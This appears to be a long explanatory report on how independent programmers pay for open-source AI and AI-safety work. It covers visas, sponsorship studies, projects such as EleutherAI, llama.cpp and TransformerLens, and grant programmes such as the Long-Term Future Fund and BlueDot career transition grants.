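Britain's Skilled Worker visa also depends on a sponsor. Since July 2025 most new applicants have needed a salary of at least £41,700 or the standard rate for their occupation, whichever is higher. Someone who loses the job usually has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. The British rules restrict side projects less than the American rules do, because they allow unpaid voluntary work and up to 20 hours a week of extra paid work in an eligible occupation.

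The Global Talent visa suits independent programmers much better. Holders don't need a job, and they can work for an employer, freelance, start a company or live on savings. Most applicants need an endorsement from an approved body that judges their record. At 2025 rates, a five-year visa costs about £5,900, most of it a charge for using the health service. Recent graduates of leading foreign universities can instead apply for a High Potential Individual visa, which usually lasts two years and lets them work for anyone or for themselves.

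A programmer who expects to go independent therefore has good reason to look at visas before accepting a company job. Two engineers with the same savings and the same project can have very different amounts of time to work on it if one holds an H-1B and the other a Global Talent visa.

### Do companies take engineers away from independent work?

One view is that companies hire away the people independent projects need most. An engineer who has built a respected safety tool on a small grant has shown the skill that companies want. After the engineer joins one, the tool may lose its main developer, and the engineer's next tool may stay secret. Akcigit and colleagues found that academics who moved to industry similarly published less.

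Donors cannot easily outbid AI companies for staff. Manifund's estimates for 13 funders of AI safety add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, a total that includes some double counting and some money for other risks. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in one quarter.

The opposite view is that companies now pay for more safety and open-source work than anyone else. If Anthropic spent only 5% of its staff costs on safety, that would be about $340 million a year, more than any funder on Manifund's list except Coefficient Giving. Company researchers can also study unreleased models, using far more computing power than a charity could buy. Meta's engineers built much of PyTorch, the open-source software that many independent researchers use to train their models.

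But company managers decide how long such work continues. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. He moved to Anthropic to continue the research.

Whether a hire adds to AI safety or open-source work depends on what the engineer would otherwise have done. Someone who leaves an advertising company to test AI models for dangerous behaviour adds 2,000 hours a year to safety research, but the same number is lost when someone gives up an independent safety project to make a chatbot faster. Many more programmers work in ordinary software jobs than in independent safety research, so companies have almost certainly increased the total time people spend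 on advanced AI. They have probably increased paid safety work too, but the independent groups that check the companies' claims may have lost some of their best engineers.

High pay also attracts people who care little about the purpose of the work. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that Anthropic has asked candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The IPO will test existing staff with large gains instead. Some will donate part of their gains, and others can now afford to work on whatever they like without a grant. Many employees will be able to sell a much larger part of their shares after the company reports its 2026 results.

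## Unpaid and sponsored work on open-source AI software

A programmer who doesn't work for an AI company can still write AI software and publish it as open source. Much of the code that independent AI researchers rely on began as spare-time projects by people who earned a living from other work. Some of these projects later attracted donations, grants or an employer. Because the code and its history are public, economists have measured some of the effects of that money.

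### How much of the work is unpaid

Tidelift, a company that collected fees from businesses and paid maintainers to look after the programs those businesses used, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024. *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports the main result. *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* splits that 60% into the 44% of all respondents who would have liked some pay and the 16% who wanted none. A quarter of respondents received donations, and 24% did the work as part of a salaried job. In the previous survey, in late 2022, 60% also called themselves unpaid hobbyists, and only 13% earned most or all of their income from maintenance, according to *Despite increasing demands most maintainers still don't get paid for their work*. Tidelift paid some of the people it surveyed, so the unpaid share among all maintainers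 may be higher.

The times when programmers save their changes suggest that companies pay for more of the work than this. A 2014 study, described in *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024), counted every change made from 9am to 5pm on weekdays as paid and concluded that companies paid for about half of open-source work. For the Firefox web browser, *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) found 55% of changes in office hours, which make up only 24% of the week. But *Towards Identifying Paid Open Source Developers* (2018) notes that students and unemployed people also write code on weekday afternoons, and that employees often work late.

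Unlike surveys, which count people, these studies count changes, and a few people make most of them. The most active 10% of Firefox developers made 87% of the changes. Developers that productive are more likely to have an employer paying for their time. In the *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (2017), 23% of 2,047 respondents had open-source work among their duties, and another 44% contributed in the course of their jobs without being required to.

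In Tidelift's 2024 survey, 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 38% had considered it, according to heise online's *Many open source maintainers quit*. Of these two groups combined, 54% said other things in life and work had taken priority, 51% had lost interest, 44% were burned out, and 38% said the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile, up from 32% in the previous survey, according to Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*. Those who cited pay were a little under a quarter of all respondents. Money probably matters more than this share suggests, since what takes priority is often a paid job.

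Open-source software may not survive when its maintainers leave. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) cites a study of 1,932 popular GitHub projects, 16% of which had been abandoned by their developers. New developers revived 128 of the abandoned projects, but the other 187 did not recover.

### What GitHub Sponsors changed

In May 2019 GitHub launched Sponsors, which lets anyone pay a programmer monthly or once. A sponsor gets no control over the work, though many programmers offer small rewards such as quicker answers to questions.

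*Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared programmers who signed up to receive sponsorship with a random sample of active users who did not, giving more weight to the people in each group who most resembled the other group. After sponsorship launched, those who signed up started 54% more new projects than the comparison group, made more changes to code and reported more problems. Fewer than a third of them had received a sponsorship by June 2022, so the hope of money seems to have produced a good deal of unpaid work. But programmers who were about to start something new may have been the most likely to sign up. The two groups had followed the same trend before the launch, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

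After their first payment, sponsored programmers started 16% fewer new projects and reported fewer problems than people who had signed up but never found a sponsor. The number of changes they made to code did not differ significantly. Conti and colleagues think the payment weakened the pleasure of doing the work for its own sake. They also considered whether the sums were too small. GitHub had matched early recipients' income for a year, up to $5,000, and output did not fall further when the matching stopped. But $5,000 is about 5% of the $96,000 that the programmer in the earlier examples needed for a year, so this is weak evidence of what a full salary would do.

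A programmer who starts fewer projects but writes as much code may be maintaining existing ones, which is what most users want. Medappa, Tunc and Li found in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software* that sponsored programmers did more maintenance, such as reviewing other people's changes, and proposed about the same number of changes themselves. They also asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. The researchers suggest that people will create software for enjoyment but need more persuasion to maintain it. They measured the effect from when a programmer became available for sponsorship, whether or not anyone then paid, so their estimate is not directly comparable with the 16%.

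An earlier study, *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), found a short rise in activity followed by a slight decline. It also found that a programmer's number of followers was the best predictor of sponsorship, which is a problem for anyone whose useful work is little known.

Few people can live on GitHub sponsorship. GitHub's *$100 million for open source* reports that sponsors have given more than $100 million through the programme, the latest $10 million in five months. At that pace they give $24 million a year, enough for 250 grants of $96,000. GitHub says the programme supports over 70,000 maintainers and organisations, so the average is about $340 a year each. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (Hiltz and Ghaleb, 2026) found far fewer accounts with a visible sponsor: 7,343 that only received sponsorship and 1,256 that both gave and received it. Even if all the money went to those 8,599 accounts,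 the average would be about $2,800 a year.

A few programmers do much better than the average. Caleb Porzio, who writes tools for building websites, told GitHub that sponsorship had allowed him to quit his job and work on them full time. Companies are the most promising source of larger sums. In 2022 they supplied nearly 40% of sponsorship money, and their average sponsorship was nearly 15 times as large as an individual's.

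### EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat group. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had described but not released. Volunteers from universities and other workplaces joined them. By the end of the year they had published the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection of text for training such models.

The volunteers worked for free, but they could not train a large model on their own computers. Google's programme for researchers lent them its AI chips, which two members used to train GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters (adjustable numbers), released in June 2021. CoreWeave, a company that rents out graphics chips, supplied the hardware for a model with 20 billion parameters, released in February 2022. Training this model took about 1,830 hours on 96 chips, or roughly 176,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would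 have cost the group about $350,000, not counting the experiments before it. CoreWeave could hope for publicity and for customers who wanted to run the model.

The founders soon left for paid jobs. In 2022 Leahy and Black helped start Conjecture, an AI safety company, and Gao went to OpenAI. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, employed some of the other contributors and provided computing power.

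In March 2023 the group became a nonprofit research institute under Stella Biderman. Its backers included Stability AI, the AI company Hugging Face, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Full-time staff could take on longer projects than volunteers. A month later the institute released Pythia, a set of 16 models, each saved at many stages of training so that researchers could study how a model learns. In June 2025, with partners at universities and companies, it released eight terabytes of text that anyone may legally reuse.

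EleutherAI therefore needed donated computing power before it needed money for wages. Its volunteers had shown what they could do before anyone paid them a salary, so raising money was much easier than it had been for Goertzel's half-built design.

### Phil Wang's implementations

Phil Wang, who publishes under the name lucidrains, reads new AI papers and writes working versions of the methods they describe. Researchers often publish a paper without code, or with code that is hard to reuse. Wang has written well over 200 of these versions. They are usually short, and other programmers can copy parts of them into their own projects. The best known include a vision model and a version of DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI announced in April 2022 without releasing its code.

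On the pages for his programs, Wang thanks Stability AI, Hugging Face, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and individual sponsors for the independence to do this work. The amounts are not public. His work is better suited to small donations than most AI projects are, because each program takes days or weeks to write and is useful on its own. If a sponsor leaves, he can write fewer programs without abandoning a large one halfway.

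The arrangement pays for code but not for training. Someone else has to find the data and computing power to train a useful model with it, and may be the first to discover whether the code works at full size. Volunteers from LAION, a group that builds open datasets, did some of the training for the open-source implementation of DALL-E 2, using computing power from Stability AI.

### llama.cpp

Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released llama.cpp in March 2023, soon after Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA language models. The program let the models run on an ordinary laptop. It stores each model parameter in about four bits instead of 16, which shrinks a seven-billion-parameter model from roughly 14 gigabytes to about four. *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (Willison, 2026) quotes Gerganov's first notes, in which he wrote that the program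 "was hacked in an evening" and might not work correctly.

Llama.cpp had begun as an evening's work, but it became a full-time job because users wanted it to run on other computers and to support the new models that companies kept releasing. Later in 2023 Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, with early money from the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, so that he could pay a small team and keep the code free.

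On 20 February 2026 the team joined Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download and sells computing services. Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) says that Gerganov and his colleagues still work full-time on llama.cpp. Two of the project's main contributors already worked at Hugging Face. According to gihyo.jp's *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026), the project remains open source and community-run, and Hugging Face provides long-term resources. The two teams also plan to make support for new models nearly automatic.

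Hugging Face has a clear reason to pay for work on llama.cpp. People download models from its site to run them with the program, so the site becomes more useful whenever the program improves. This income is more dependable than money from grateful users, but it lasts only as long as running models at home helps the company's business.

### TransformerLens

TransformerLens has a much smaller audience. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, created it in 2022 for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. It lets researchers read or change a model's internal calculations as the model processes a sentence. According to a comment on Manifund's *TransformerLens bridge funding*, over 500 public code projects depend on it, including some from Meta's researchers and from leading safety organisations.

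At the end of March 2024 Joseph Bloom, then the maintainer, asked Bryce Meyer to take over. Meyer was a software engineer with almost 15 years of experience. He recalls in *TransformerLens 2.0* that in a month of part-time work, he and other contributors dealt with every outstanding proposed change, many of which had waited a long time, and accepted about 30. He hoped to work on the project full time for at least a year.

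The Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that made grants to individuals, paid for that year. Its grants database lists $90,000 to Meyer, dated April 2024, for a year-long stipend as primary maintainer, and Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026) reproduces the entry. Longterm Wiki also lists a six-month grant of $50,000 to Meyer for interpretability tools, dated April 2023. That date is hard to reconcile with his statement in spring 2024 that he had become more involved in AI safety only in the previous nine months.

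Meyer needed more money in 2025. By then, the fund had become stricter about interpretability grants because other funders and employers had entered the field (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). On Manifund, a website where donors choose projects, Meyer asked for $10,000 to work for two months, plus $3,000 for a younger contributor. A total of $30,000 would keep him on the project until the end of the year. Nanda paid for the first two months and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had enough money to work full-time through December.

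He was asking for the equivalent of $60,000 a year, less than half the US median for software developers. A grant of that size would last the programmer in the earlier examples less than seven months.

By February 2026 Meyer needed to step back, and Jonah Larson, a former colleague, became primary maintainer. Larson released version 3.0 of TransformerLens on 17 April. In earlier versions, someone had to rewrite each new kind of model inside the library, and TransformerLens fell behind as companies released more models. The new version connects to the original model through a short adapter. Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library now supports 48 model designs and 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. He gives Meyer much of the credit for the design.

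The donors got a good return. For less than one year's starting salary at OpenAI, they paid to maintain a tool that hundreds of projects depend on and for most of a complete redesign. They did not secure the post beyond 2025, and Larson's announcement mentions no salary or grant. The Long-Term Future Fund has also closed, and a new Transformative AI Fund is its replacement (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*).

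### Why users wait for someone else to pay

Suppose that maintaining a library costs $90,000 a year and saves each of 500 research groups $1,000 worth of work. The maintenance is well worth paying for, since the groups together gain $500,000. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay $180 and come out $820 ahead. But a group that pays nothing can still download the library, and its own $180 will rarely decide whether the maintainer stays. Each group therefore does best by waiting for the others to pay, which economists call free riding. If only one group in ten pays, each payer's share rises to $1,800, which is more than the library is worth to it, so even the willing groups have reason to stop.

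A maintainer who charged for the program would lose many of the users and contributors who make it valuable. One respondent to Tidelift's survey, quoted by heise online, said most users "simply expect someone else to solve the problem for free".

Free riding is less of an obstacle to starting a project than to maintaining one, so there can be plenty of public code whose maintainers are short of time. Gerganov spent an evening on a program that he wanted to use himself, so the first version was worth writing even if nobody else paid for it. Maintenance work grows with the number of other users. As *BurnRiSc* (2026) points out, users can make unlimited requests for free, and there is no manager to reassign some of the work. OpenCog's maintainers had the same difficulty with companies that used their code.

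Coding agents make it easy to produce code, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept it. A psychologist's report for Open Source Pledge, a campaign for companies to pay maintainers, describes contributions from people who used AI without understanding the code. Agents can also reduce a maintainer's workload when the maintainer controls them. Larson, for example, is building one that drafts the adapter for a new model.

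A user who gains more from a project than its whole cost will pay for it even if nobody else does. Hugging Face is in that position with llama.cpp. Projects with hundreds of users who each benefit modestly, such as TransformerLens, need a donor who considers the benefit to everyone.

### Which kinds of support last

| Support | Typical money | How long it lasts | What the payer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
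| Small recurring donations | a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year | until sponsors cancel | little, sometimes quicker help |
| Individual grant, as for TransformerLens | $90,000 | one year | the work in the application |
| Venture firm's grant | often undisclosed | usually a single grant | continued open work |
| German public contract | €50,000 or more | months to a few years | agreed improvements |
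| Company job, as for llama.cpp | a salary | while it suits the company | work that helps the business |

Andreessen Horowitz began its grants for open-source AI in August 2023. It said they were not investments, so recipients would not have to produce a financial return. vLLM's developers were among the first recipients. Their program, which came from Berkeley, lets one set of chips serve many users of a language model. In January 2026 some of vLLM's creators announced a company, Inferact, with $150 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed. A grant can give a venture firm an early relationship with people who may later start a company, so someone maintaining a tool with no commercial future is less likely to receive one.

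Governments can pay for software whose benefits are spread too widely for any one company to fund it. Germany set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, in 2022. By late 2024 it had put more than €23 million into about 60 projects, an average of nearly €400,000 each. It gave €1 million under one contract to GNOME, a desktop for Linux computers. The agency pays for widely used basic software, so most experimental AI programs would not qualify, though they run on software of that kind.

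American public money for open AI goes mainly to institutions. The National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a project led by Northeastern University that lets researchers examine the inner workings of large models. In August 2025 it announced $75 million, alongside $77 million from Nvidia, for the Allen Institute for AI and its partners to build open models for science. A programmer can earn a steady income from such a project, but usually must first be hired by one of the institutions.

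For a programmer with rent to pay, the size of a grant matters less than whether another will follow. Meyer had to look for money again after a year, while the llama.cpp team has salaries. But the team now depends on one company, whereas a maintainer with 200 sponsors can lose any one of them without much harm. A programmer could reasonably use a grant to build up a project and then look for a job at a company that depends on it.

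### Projects that did well without wages

EleutherAI's volunteers trained a six-billion-parameter model within a year of the group's first conversation, and llama.cpp attracted a large following before Gerganov had a company. Both cases are evidence that people can write important AI software without full-time pay. Unpaid contributors also have freedoms that employees lack. They can work on whatever interests them and leave when they lose interest, and no client can dictate what they build.

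But many of the volunteers had university funding, a day job or savings to live on, and people without any of these are missing from the success stories. Dries Buytaert, who created the website software Drupal, notes in *Commercial sponsorship and Open Source sustainability* (dri.es) that most developers have to make a living first, and that free time outside work is a privilege some groups rarely have.

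The volunteer projects also brought unusually quick rewards. A released model or a popular program can show an employer someone's ability better than an interview can, and AI companies were hiring. Zhang and colleagues believe that Anthropic hired some of the independent researchers whose interpretability work the Long-Term Future Fund had supported. Two of EleutherAI's three founders had started a company within two years.

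## Grants that pay individuals to leave their jobs

The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for a year of work on TransformerLens, made more than 800 grants between 2017 and 2026, many of them to individuals. Some were career transition grants, which let people leave a job, or put off looking for one, while they learned about AI safety or started a project. A programmer can get such a grant without a doctorate, an investor or a client. But the grants usually last only a few months, and the programmer has to give up a salary to take one.

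### One grant from application to last payment

BlueDot Impact, which began in 2022 by teaching courses on AI safety, now runs one of the main programmes. It pays $20,000 to $200,000 for a full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity, according to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*. For example, an engineer who earns $120,000 might ask for $96,000, the amount the programmer in the earlier examples needed, to spend a year building tools for testing AI models.

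BlueDot's application form takes about 45 minutes to fill in, but gathering the evidence takes much longer. Applicants provide work samples, milestones, a simple budget and an explanation of how the work could help prevent a catastrophe. BlueDot wants to see recent action as well as an intention to enter the field, so the engineer needs to show work done on evenings and weekends. Code written for an employer is usually confidential, and the employer may also own what the engineer wrote at home.

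If the application is promising, BlueDot may contact a reference and interview the applicant. A former colleague is a safer reference than the engineer's current manager, because asking the manager would reveal a plan to resign that may not go ahead.

Manifund puts the average decision time at 12 days. Resigning on the day of approval would still be risky, because the two sides must then agree on the amount, duration and any milestones, and BlueDot must be legally able to pay. It cannot send money to 23 countries, including India and China. A grant can also fall through after the funder has announced it. On 3 October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation it had published three days earlier, because it objected to the researcher's public statements. It is safest to sign the agreement and receive the first payment before giving notice. The start date must also allow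 for the notice period, which is often three months for a senior engineer in Britain.

BlueDot describes the money as a fellowship grant, not a salary or a fee for services. It doesn't issue the tax forms that American employers and clients send out, and it tells recipients to find their own tax adviser. Americans generally still owe tax on a stipend for living costs, and nobody withholds it for them. At the flat 25% rate used earlier, the engineer has to set aside $24,000 of the $96,000.

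The payment date can change the tax bill because Americans usually owe tax on income for the year they receive it. If the engineer earned $90,000 by the end of September and received the whole grant in October, that year's income would be $186,000 and the next year's could be nothing. Part of the grant would then be taxed at a higher rate than if half of it had arrived in January.

During the grant, the engineer sends BlueDot a short update every week and talks regularly with its staff. This is more supervision than many independent researchers get, and it may help someone who works alone at home. The engineer can't stretch the money by taking a part-time job, even for one day a week. An engineer who finds a full-time job halfway through has to return the unspent money, so the grant can't be used to build up savings.

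BlueDot asks for a report at the end but does not promise another grant. A grantee has no sick pay, and someone who resigned from their last job usually can't claim unemployment benefit when the grant runs out.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

When the Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, hardly anyone else made small grants to individuals for AI safety work. The fund was a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports people who want to do as much good as they can with their money or careers. It accepted applications for almost anything that might reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and most of its money eventually went to work on AI.

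Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) describes how quickly the fund grew. She joined in 2020, when the fund took applications in three rounds a year, and became its chair in February 2021. She let people apply at any time and stopped requiring a public report on every grant.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
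| Share accepted | 16% | 30% |
| Total | $1.3 million | $9.1 million |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

Applications quadrupled, but an applicant's chance of success still nearly doubled. The average grant hardly changed, so the extra money funded more people rather than longer or better-paid projects.

The fund had few staff to handle this. Its managers typically gave it three to ten hours a week on top of other jobs, and only one person worked full-time for EA Funds, the CEA project that ran this fund and several others. From January 2022 to April 2023, half of applicants had an answer within 29 days. The average wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited a very long time. A critic pointed out in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a discussion with the fund's managers (Zhang, 2023), that the website still promised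 a decision within eight weeks. Someone with long experience of charity fundraising replied that two months was probably faster than 80% of institutional funders. That comparison with other foundations is fair, but an engineer may be comparing the wait with a job offer that expires in a week.

Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, commented on Bergal's post that the shortage of time had also affected who received money. Managers relied on their own acquaintances and on other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew of were much more likely to succeed. A programmer at a bank in Ohio could be as capable as someone in Berkeley's AI safety community but have nobody to vouch for them.

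### How the fund set stipends

The managers commonly offered about 70% of what they expected an applicant to earn for similar work in industry. They wanted people to be able to change careers without a huge sacrifice, but also to save money and discourage applicants who were mainly after easy pay. For a programmer who could earn the US median of $133,080, 70% is about $93,000, close to the $96,000 in the earlier examples. For a beginner at OpenAI earning $295,000 plus shares, 70% of the salary alone is about $206,000.

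One manager thought self-employed people needed to earn 20% to 40% more than employees to cover insurance and similar costs. If they need 30% more, a grant worth 70% of a salary leaves its recipient about as well off as an employee earning 54% of that salary.

Stipends varied widely with the person and the place. Grants for six months of work included $6,000 for someone in Buenos Aires and $65,000 for someone moving into technical AI safety.

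According to Zhang, unusually high requests were among the things the managers argued about most. Some wanted to consider only what the work was likely to achieve for the money. Others cared about fairness between grantees, or thought that grantees and managers should make similar sacrifices. Deciding how much to pay doctoral students was particularly hard. Most of those who applied did not want to be professors and had gone to graduate school to find good supervision. A grant of 70% of an industry salary would have been far more than other students' stipends, but an ordinary stipend would have left them worse off than other grantees whose work might be less useful.

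### What the FTX collapse did to grantees

In February 2022 FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund, a charitable fund that quickly became one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risks. On 10 November that year the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Anyone who had resigned because they were promised a grant now had neither the salary nor the grant. It was also a bad time for programmers to look for work, because Meta had announced 11,000 redundancies that week. People who had already received FTX money did not know whether they could safely spend it, because a bankrupt company's lawyers can try to recover payments made before it failed. Some organisations stopped spending theirs, and AI Safety Camp, a research course, had funds frozen.

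Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, invited affected grantees to apply for funding. Many people also turned to the Long-Term Future Fund, where applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month by early 2023. Bergal wrote that each decision had also become harder because there was less money overall, and that the aftermath of the collapse had overwhelmed at least one manager.

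The fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022. Based on its managers' ratings, 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have fallen short of the new standard. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve and had been spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the applications it still thought good enough to fund.

Being put on hold is arguably worse for employed programmers than being rejected, because they don't know when to resign and have no clear reason to make other plans. Not everyone knew about the policy. One person who applied at the end of April emailed twice over the next four months and got no reply.

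The collapse also showed that a second funder gives grantees little protection when both funders depend on the same few donors. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. Grantees who lost their FTX money and applied elsewhere competed with one another for what the remaining donors could spare.

### Why the managers closed the fund

The fund never again gave as much as it did in 2022. Manifund says the fund usually gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, although Zhang reported about $10 million for 2022. The fund's public database lists only 20 grants for 2025, totaling $1.2 million. In August 2026, its managers announced that they were closing it.

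*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons for the closure. Other organisations were by then making large numbers of grants for technical AI safety work and for career changes. The fund's managers also had other work that they thought more valuable. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a new way of distributing grants. The manager who wrote the announcement doubted that full-time grantmakers could judge AI projects well, since they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work themselves.

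The law was another reason. An American charity that pays an individual must be able to show that the money serves a charitable purpose and not just the recipient's private benefit. This is easier to show when the recipient is another charity with the same duty. A grant that lets an engineer study at home for six months is harder to justify, because most of the money pays the engineer's rent. The fund's lawyers had already asked it to publish its eligibility rules and its reasons for paying such large stipends.

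Most of the fund's grants fitted comfortably within what CEA could do, but the manager wrote that many of the most promising ones did not, including some to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics. These grants took disproportionate time and exposed CEA to disproportionate risk, so the manager had begun to avoid considering some kinds of grant. The manager thought CEA's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

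The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. They gave the successor a new name because they thought the old fund's track record belonged to the people who had made its decisions, and that the new team should build its own.

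### Where a programmer could apply in late 2026

By the time the fund closed, individuals had more places to apply for grants than in 2017. Most of the figures in the table come from Manifund's digest of 1 November 2026.

| Programme | Size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot career transition grants | $20,000–$200,000 | 12 days on average |
| BlueDot rapid grants | up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
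| Transformative AI Fund | usually $10,000–$150,000 | 6–8 weeks, longer at present |
| Manifund regranting | from under $100 to $200,000 | often days |
| Lightcone Commons | no stated range | about two months in the first round |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no stated range | first response within 21 days |
| Halcyon Futures career grants | up to $500,000 | no stated time |

On 4 September 2026, BlueDot took over *Career development and transition funding*, Coefficient Giving's programme for people changing careers. Applicants now get an answer sooner than they did under the old programme, which aimed to decide within six weeks. But some of them have lost a source of money. Coefficient Giving accepted applicants from any country and paid for graduate study. BlueDot generally does not fund master's degrees or doctorates, and it cannot pay people in India or China, which have two of the world's largest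 populations of programmers.

A grant from Coefficient Giving let Alexandra Souly quit her job as a software engineer at Microsoft and paid for her master's degree in machine learning at University College London. After an internship at Berkeley, she joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute, where she tests advanced models. An engineer who wanted BlueDot to fund the same route would have to argue for an exception.

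The Long-Term Future Fund's successor is always open to applications and makes early-stage grants to individuals as well as organisations, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, which may help it avoid the old fund's delays. Its starting money would pay for only nine grants of $96,000, so the number of grants it can make depends largely on how much more it raises. By 1 November it had not published any grants.

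Manifund gives chosen individuals, called regrantors, a budget to make grants on their own judgement. An applicant posts a public proposal and needs to convince only one regrantor. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million by 22 regrantors. In September 2025 one of them gave $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering, equivalent to $128,000 a year. Another made two grants of $10,000 for three months of full-time work on Inspect, an open-source program for testing AI models.

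Regranting is quick because it needs no committee, but Kagan's worry about personal networks applies even more strongly here. An employer can learn from a public proposal that the engineer wants to leave. Individuals also compete with organisations for the money. In the 2025 funding cycle, three organisations received about a third of the $2 million the regrantors gave away.

Lightcone Commons collects applications for several donors at once. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several donors want to pay for the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. For example, if one donor is giving $10 million and another $5 million, they would pay $60,000 and $30,000 of a $90,000 stipend. One application can reach donors who would never have read a separate letter, and individuals can apply without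 setting up a charity.

The first Lightcone Commons round closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due two months later. The organisers expected it to give away about $45 million. They had published no list of grants by 1 November, although at least one recipient had announced its grant. They hope to hold a round every month. Invited grantors can also pay a project immediately and recover the money from the next round, which would suit a programmer whose current grant is about to end.

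Halcyon Futures offers the largest sums to people changing careers, but it mainly helps start new organisations, and applicants can contact it only by email. It says it has supported 200 career transitions. The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. The fund takes applications from individuals at any stage of their careers.

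The programmes in the table share some donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, and Moskovitz also donates to Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn supports both Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If one of these donors cut back sharply, an applicant might lose several possible sources of funding at once, as happened in 2022.

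### How much of a wage the grants replace

By 1 November 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, according to Manifund. Almost nobody could leave a job for the average grant of about $7,200, but that average combines programmes with very different purposes. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 84 career transition grants worth $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each, and 1,359 rapid grants worth $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each.

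The programmer in the earlier examples needs $8,000 a month before tax. The next table shows how long that programmer could live on an average grant from each source.

| Source | Average grant | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | $3,200 | 12 days |
| Manifund regranting | $15,400 | 1.9 months |
| grantmaking.ai round, 2026 | $30,300 | 3.8 months |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | $34,600 | 4.3 months |
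| BlueDot career transition grants | $63,100 | 7.9 months |

Many of the smaller grants paid for a conference trip, an event or computing time, and were never meant as wages. Someone in a cheaper country could also live on the same money for much longer. Still, only the amount in the last row comes close to a year's income for a single American. The engineer with a family, who needed $117,700 a year, could live on the average transition grant for about six and a half months.

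BlueDot Impact has made its small grants more useful to people without a salary. Under its older rules, in *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, it typically did not pay for the recipient's time, and only people on its courses could apply. Its current rules, in *Rapid Grants*, allow funding for time and living costs. The maximum grant of $20,000 would support the programmer for about ten weeks, enough to test an idea between jobs.

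The grantmaking.ai round shows how hard it can be to get even a few months' pay. In the summer of 2026, the new platform, housed at Manifund, offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. It received 581 applications and funded 33, or 6%. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed applicants got nothing from the round.

Before the round, a volunteer with a full-time job told the organisers that $5,000 would make no difference. The volunteer would quit only if donors together pledged enough to live on. An organiser advised the volunteer to ask for the smallest amount that would make quitting possible, perhaps $30,000 for six months, and thought that excellent applicants were scarcer than money. The advice was sensible, because a smaller grant would not have freed any of the volunteer's working hours. The results suggest that the organiser was too optimistic about funding, at least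 for that round.

BlueDot's 84 transition grants would together pay for about 55 years of work at $96,000 a year. Coefficient Giving plans to spend about $1 billion on catastrophic risks in 2026, most of it through organisations. In July it announced a single grant of $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, 30 times the total of BlueDot's transition grants.

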